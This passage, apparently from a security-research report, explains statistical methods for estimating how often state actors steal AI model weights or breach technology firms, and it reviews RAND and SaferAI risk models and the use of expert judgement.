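Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly rates for theft of the most valuable asset are 0.5% for companies of similar revenue, 1% for software and cloud companies, 2% for chip makers and 5% for security vendors. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, its expected loss is between $5 million and $50 million a year. A finance director could reasonably object that a tenfold range is too wide to base a budget on, and that managers will pick the end they prefer.

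The objection is right for some decisions but not for all. A security measure pays for itself if the true rate is above:

**break-even rate = yearly cost ÷ (loss from a theft × fraction of thefts prevented)**

If a measure prevents half of all thefts and costs $2 million a year, the break-even rate is 0.4%, so it is worth buying whichever class is right. At $30 million a year the break-even rate is 6%, and the measure isn't worth buying under any of the classes. At $15 million the break-even rate is 3%, which falls within the range, so the purchase makes sense only if the developer's risk is closer to a security vendor's than to a chip maker's. That question is narrower than which class is correct, and people who know the developer's systems can argue about it with evidence.

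An analyst can also combine a narrow class with a broad one. Cyentia estimates its rates for industries and revenue groups with random-effects models, which generally pull the estimate for a small group towards the overall average. A simple way to combine classes is to treat the broad class as extra firm-years. The eight companies in the earlier example had six intrusions in 120 firm-years. If a broad class has a rate of 2% and the analyst gives it the weight of 100 firm-years, it adds two intrusions, and the combined rate is 8 ÷ 220, or 3.6%. With a weight of 1,000 firm-years, the combined rate is 2.3%. With enough data, the analyst could estimate the weight from how much the classes really differ, but with six intrusions the analyst must choose it largely by judgement.

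The true rate could also be higher than the highest rate for any class of firms, because the data for every class omit intrusions that nobody found or disclosed. The range of class rates is therefore not a confidence interval.

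## Can the figures be corrected into a usable rate?

A rate calculated from known intrusions leaves out the ones that nobody found or disclosed, so an analyst might try to estimate how many are missing and add them. Avanzi and colleagues could do this for late breach notices because they could measure the usual delay. Many espionage cases never become known, so there is no delay to measure and the analyst has to assume how many are missing.

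### Reweighting the recorded cases

Reweighting corrects a dataset with the wrong mix of cases. The analyst sorts the breaches into groups, such as industries or company sizes, and works out the espionage share in each group. The corrected share is then an average of these:

**corrected share = sum over groups of (group's true share of all breaches × espionage share in that group)**

Suppose a dataset has 900 breaches at hospitals, 9 of them espionage, and 100 at software companies, 20 of them espionage. The overall espionage share is 2.9%. If software companies really suffer 30% of all breaches in the two industries, the corrected share is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20%, or 6.7%.

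Weighting by industry assumes that the recorded breaches in each group are typical of that group. But espionage is harder to detect than ransomware in every industry. If the dataset included all the other breaches at software companies but only a quarter of their espionage cases, the true espionage share there would be 50% instead of the recorded 20%, and changing the industry weights would not correct the error.

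Reweighting also can't add a kind of case that is missing from the data. In the 2026 DBIR, the recorded motive was financial in 100% of breaches at small businesses. An analyst who gave those businesses ten times as much weight would still find almost no espionage among them.

A further problem with weighting by contributor is that a few contributors supply a lot of the data while many supply only a few records, as Verizon acknowledged in the 2023 DBIR. In the earlier example of an insurer with 5,000 ransomware cases and a national agency with 50 espionage cases, espionage makes up 1% of the pool if every case counts equally but 50% if each contributor does. To choose between these weightings, the analyst would need to know what share of all breaches each contributor can see. Whatever weights the analyst chooses, the result is still a share of breaches, not a rate.

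### Dividing by the recording chain

If one espionage case in ten gets into a database, an analyst can multiply the recorded number by ten. More generally:

**true cases = recorded cases ÷ (P(detected) × P(recognised and disclosed | detected) × P(recorded | disclosed))**

The ranges in this table are illustrations, not findings.

| Step | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 0.3 to 0.7 | Dwell times, but only for intrusions that somebody found |
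| Recognised as espionage and disclosed | 0.05 to 0.3 | Studies of incidents in general, and what experts remember |
| Recorded | 0.3 to 0.8 | None yet for espionage, but anyone could look up known cases in the VCDB |

With the highest value at each step, 16.8% of cases are recorded, so the recorded rate must be multiplied by about 6 to get the true rate. With the lowest values, 0.45% are recorded and the multiplier is about 220. A recorded rate of 0.1% a year could therefore mean a true rate of anywhere from 0.6% to 22%.

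Taking a middle value doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the middle is calculated. The midpoints of the three ranges give a multiplier of 21, the geometric mean of the two extreme multipliers is 36, and their ordinary average is 114.

The highest multiplier is 37 times the lowest, but more evidence about one step would narrow that range. Checking enough known cases to establish the recording probability exactly would reduce the ratio from 37 to 14. Knowing the probability of recognition and disclosure instead would reduce it from 37 to about 6, but that probability is much harder to measure.

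*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 security and AI experts. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This suggests that such attacks are rarely disclosed, but "vast majority" could mean 80% or 99%. Correcting for undisclosed attacks alone would mean multiplying the public count by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second. The experts were also talking about attacks on all kinds of targets, including governments.

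Recording is the easiest step to improve. Guo and colleagues used a language model to read a news site with more than 35,000 articles on breaches and related subjects, and identified more than 11,000 incidents with a known victim, date and type. Automated reading can add more published cases to databases, but it can't find a theft that no article mentions.

The probability for each step must also apply to the cases that reach that step. When an intelligence agency tells a company that foreign spies are in its network, the company learns of the intrusion and its purpose at the same time. An analyst who also multiplied by a general probability of recognizing spying would make the correction too large for such cases.

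### When the recorded number is zero

The method fails in a different way for stolen model weights. As of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing news reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. But a leak isn't necessarily a theft, and neither of these leaks is known to be a case of state espionage.

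Zero multiplied by 220 is still zero. The analyst can instead correct the highest rate that is compatible with seeing no thefts:

**highest compatible rate = 3 ÷ (firm-years × share of thefts that get recorded)**

The 3 is used because, when the expected number of recorded thefts is three, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none. For the ten developers in the earlier example, with 50 firm-years, the limit is 6% a year if every theft is recorded. If 16.8% of thefts are recorded, the limit rises to 36%. If only 0.45% are recorded, the limit is 13 thefts per firm per year, so the lack of known thefts rules out almost nothing.

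### Estimating what two lists miss

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An analyst can apply the same method to two lists of intrusions. Suppose list A has 40 cases, list B has 30, and 15 are on both. List A contains half the cases on list B, so it presumably contains half of all cases:

**estimated total = cases on A × cases on B ÷ cases on both = 40 × 30 ÷ 15 = 80**

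Together, the two lists contain 55 different cases, so another 25 would be on neither. Because these numbers are small, a standard 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 58 to 99.

Hajizada and Moore compared annual reports with the Hackmageddon list for a random sample of listed companies. The annual reports mentioned 20 attacks, the list had 11, and five were in both. This overlap gives an estimated total of 44 attacks, of which 18 were in neither source. One more match would have lowered the estimate to 37, and one fewer would have raised it to 55. The estimate covers attacks of all kinds, not just espionage.

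Errors in matching matter for the same reason. If the analyst with lists of 40 and 30 failed to recognise five of the 15 shared cases, the estimate would rise from 80 to 120. The analyst also needs to know which source each record came from. Guo and colleagues removed duplicates when they merged their databases, which makes sense for building one dataset, but this method requires the duplicates.

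The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Publicity breaks this assumption. Suppose there were 180 intrusions, and 12 were so famous that both lists included them. Of the other 168, list A has 28 and list B has 18, with three in common. List A again has 40 cases in total and list B has 30, with 15 in common, so the estimate is again 80, less than half the true number.

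Setting the 12 famous cases aside would fix this example, because 28 × 18 ÷ 3 gives the correct 168. Real cases vary in publicity by degree, so an analyst can't separate them this neatly. One list may also have copied from the other, as the Council on Foreign Relations did when it used the CSIS timeline as a source for its tracker. Copying adds matches and makes the estimate too low. If the lists cover different countries, they have too few matches and the estimate is too high.

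A more basic problem is that some intrusions could never appear on any list. Suppose the two lists are independent but both rely on public reports, and that 80 intrusions became public while 800 stayed secret. The estimate of 80 would be correct for the public intrusions but would leave out the secret ones. It would still be 80 if 8,000 had stayed secret.

A list of intrusions that doesn't depend on publicity would be much more useful. If a government agency secretly knew of 60 intrusions at technology companies and found six of them on a public list, it could announce, without naming anyone, that the list covered about 10% of such intrusions. That figure would be too high if the agency had also missed the best-hidden intrusions.

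### Using the count as a minimum

An analyst can avoid estimating the missing cases by treating the recorded number of intrusions as a minimum. This reading is supported by RAND's warning that an analysis based only on detected operations "would systematically underestimate" how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are.

A minimum rate can be enough to justify buying a security measure. In the invented example of 20 technology companies, the lower end of the 95% interval was 0.7% a year. A measure that pays for itself at a rate of 0.4% is worth buying even at that lower end, and any intrusions missing from the record strengthen the case. But a minimum can't show that a measure isn't worth buying, because the true rate may be higher.

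The minimum also depends on the recorded cases being real and the count of firms being complete. If investigators wrongly blamed a state for two of the six cases, or the analyst left out similar companies with no known intrusion, the minimum could be above the true rate. For stolen weights, the minimum is zero, which doesn't help with any decision.

Minimums from different years are hard to compare. Avanzi and colleagues point out that growing media attention and more sources can raise the count in commercial and public databases even if the risk stays the same.

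### Using the data for other parts of a risk model

Breach and insurance data need less correction for events they record well, such as ransomware. With the 95% chance per step assumed earlier, the multiplier is only about 1.2. Claims per policy can therefore give a reasonable starting rate for ransomware at insured companies, with an allowance for attacks that cost less than the deductible.

Claims are also useful for measuring costs. Verizon's Breach Impact Study estimates the total cost of each incident by adding the deductible to what the insurer paid or expected to pay. These figures leave out claims with no recorded loss.

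| | Median cost | Highest 2.5% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | $83,000 | More than $5 million |
| Revenue above $250 million | $283,000 | More than $22 million |
| Attacks or faults in suppliers' software | $253,000 | More than $100 million |

A developer could use the second row to budget for a criminal attack and the third to decide how much to rely on a single software supplier. Neither row gives the cost of espionage, because the totals include ransoms and lost income, which a quiet theft wouldn't cause. Only the spending on investigation and recovery also applies to espionage, and a spy who has been inside for a year may take longer to investigate than a ransomware gang.

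Reports of how intruders got in can help a developer decide which weaknesses to fix first, if the routes used in known cases resemble those used in unknown ones. The BRICKSTORM intruders chose network appliances that security teams often fail to monitor, so a ranking based on detected break-ins could place that route too low.

### Where published risk models get their probabilities

Risk models for advanced AI mostly rely on experts. RAND's 2024 report is one example, and its successor, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to stolen research. A third example, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It estimates how much AI helps attackers, which is different from the risk of theft from AI developers,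 but one of its nine models covers state espionage.

| | RAND | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 interviews | 20 workshop participants and eight interviews | Nine for one ransomware model, plus reviewers |
| Use of breach data | Past cases, to show that a method of attack works | Past cases, for the same purpose | Public reports, for starting values |
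| Result | Scores from 1 to 5 for 38 methods | Scores from 1 to 5 for 44 methods | Yearly losses in dollars |
| Yearly chance of theft from an AI developer | None | None | None |

RAND divides attacks into five classes, from amateur attempts that cost up to $1,000 to top-priority state operations that can cost $1 billion. Each score describes how likely a single operation of a given class is to succeed with a given method, such as bribing an employee. RAND assumes the target is an average technology company with only basic security. A method counts as successful even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a score of 4 doesn't mean an 80% chance of theft.

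To get a yearly probability, an analyst would need the chance that a whole operation succeeds against the developer's actual defences, and the number of operations it faces:

**yearly chance of theft = 1 − (1 − P(one operation succeeds))^(operations per year)**

If each operation has a 10% chance of succeeding, a developer targeted once a year has a 10% chance of theft that year, and one targeted five times has a 41% chance. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 ordinary state-level operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. It doesn't estimate how many of either kind would target a particular developer.

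Public cases can correct RAND's scores in only one direction. RAND disregarded an expert's claim that a method was infeasible if a known attacker had used it. But the absence of a public case couldn't disprove a claim that a method was feasible, because state attacks so often stay secret.

In the 2026 successor, experts answered yes or no to whether each method was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. If the scale follows the share of experts who said yes, it measures agreement more than likelihood, and a method that every expert considered barely feasible could get the highest score.

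Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe thefts that most breach data don't include. A researcher can give away a valuable training method in a brief conversation, or a visitor can read it from a screen. Neither involves breaking into a computer, so a correction based on network intrusions would leave such cases out, however large the multiplier.

The successor report describes what protection a developer would need against a given class of attacker and leaves each developer to judge whether that protection is worth the cost. Another successor, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), presents a design for facilities that could protect models against the most advanced states. Neither task requires an estimate of how often the attacks happen.

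Murray and colleagues come closest to a yearly rate. Following the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, they calculate:

**yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(attempt succeeds) × damage per success**

Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of successful attacks a year. The same structure could work for theft from AI developers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four states each make five attempts a year against a group of ten developers, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The group would then suffer an average of 0.4 successful thefts a year, or 4% per firm-year.

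To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues split it into steps, such as getting in, finding the data and taking it out. They then multiply together the chances of each step succeeding given that the previous one did. Small errors in these chances compound quickly. A ten-step attack has a 35% chance of success if each step has a 90% chance, but only 11% if each has an 80% chance.

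The models' starting values come from news reports, government agencies, police and security companies, and an expert then reviewed each model. The modellers say that much of the data they would like isn't public. Attackers reveal little, especially about failures, and victims can report only what they have detected. Data on how often each step succeeds are rare, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. The models of state attacks describe steps such as the initial break-in only in general terms, because the methods are often unknown or vary too much.

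The espionage model covers attacks on defence contractors, government facilities and communications, so it also leaves out companies like an AI developer. Murray and colleagues group information technology with banks and hospitals, which they expect to attract attackers who want money or data.

AI developers' published safety frameworks usually need no probability of theft. Murray and colleagues describe them as if-then rules, in which developers apply certain safeguards if a test shows a dangerous capability. They object that this never measures the risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. These commitments specify which attackers to defend against but not how often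 they would succeed.

A developer's internal risk reports may contain more than public databases do. RAND notes that developers have security information they can't responsibly publish. A developer can count the attempts it has blocked, which public databases rarely include, but not those it failed to detect.

### Can experts fill the gap?

Experts may know about cases that no public source contains. RAND interviewed six government specialists in national security, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. Experts can also allow for a particular company's defences and for attack methods too new to appear in past data. Murray and colleagues note that the nuclear industry already uses expert estimates where direct evidence is missing, and that publishing numbers lets people see exactly where they disagree.

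But outsiders can't check an estimate that depends on secret cases, and experts who haven't seen such cases may be relying on the same incomplete reports as everyone else. Experts also get little feedback on their estimates, because unlike a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether it rained, they may never learn whether an undetected theft happened.

RAND's experts disagreed much more about states, the attackers that matter most here, than about amateurs and criminals. They also disagreed more about bribery, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers than about ordinary hacking. Where they disagreed widely, at least some of them were wrong, and they could also have been wrong where they agreed.

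Murray and colleagues tested whether experts know how uncertain they are. Nine experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor in a ransomware model, discussed their answers, then estimated again. An expert whose guess is far from the group's average has some reason to give a wider range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, but it ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts adjusted much better than others. The test measures consistency rather than accuracy, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group could be far from the truth.

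The experts' estimates also varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Calculating a yearly rate of theft still requires both the number of attackers and how often they try.

The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make the estimates for the other eight risk models, including espionage. They had Claude play five security experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. These estimates cover how much AI would help attackers, not the starting values. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk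 were sometimes more than ten times as high as Claude's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

A developer could test its own experts on questions whose answers will become known, such as how many listed companies will report a cyber incident next year. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the answer. If only ten do, the expert is overconfident, which would be a reason for caution about their estimates of state theft. An expert who does well on these questions could still estimate state theft badly.

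An analyst can also combine expert judgement with the record by treating the experts' estimate as extra firm-years, as with a broad class of firms:

**combined rate = (experts' thefts + recorded thefts) ÷ (experts' firm-years + real firm-years × share of thefts that get recorded)**

Suppose the experts estimate that 5% of firms have their weights stolen each year, and the analyst treats this estimate as equal to 20 firm-years of data with one theft. The record for ten developers shows no thefts in 50 firm-years. If every theft is recorded, the combined rate is 1 ÷ 70, or 1.4%. If only one theft in ten is recorded, the 50 firm-years count as five, and the combined rate is 1 ÷ 25, or 4%. The less likely a theft is to become known, the less a clean record should change the experts' estimate. But if the experts had already lowered their estimate because they knew of no thefts, the analyst would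 be counting the clean record twice.
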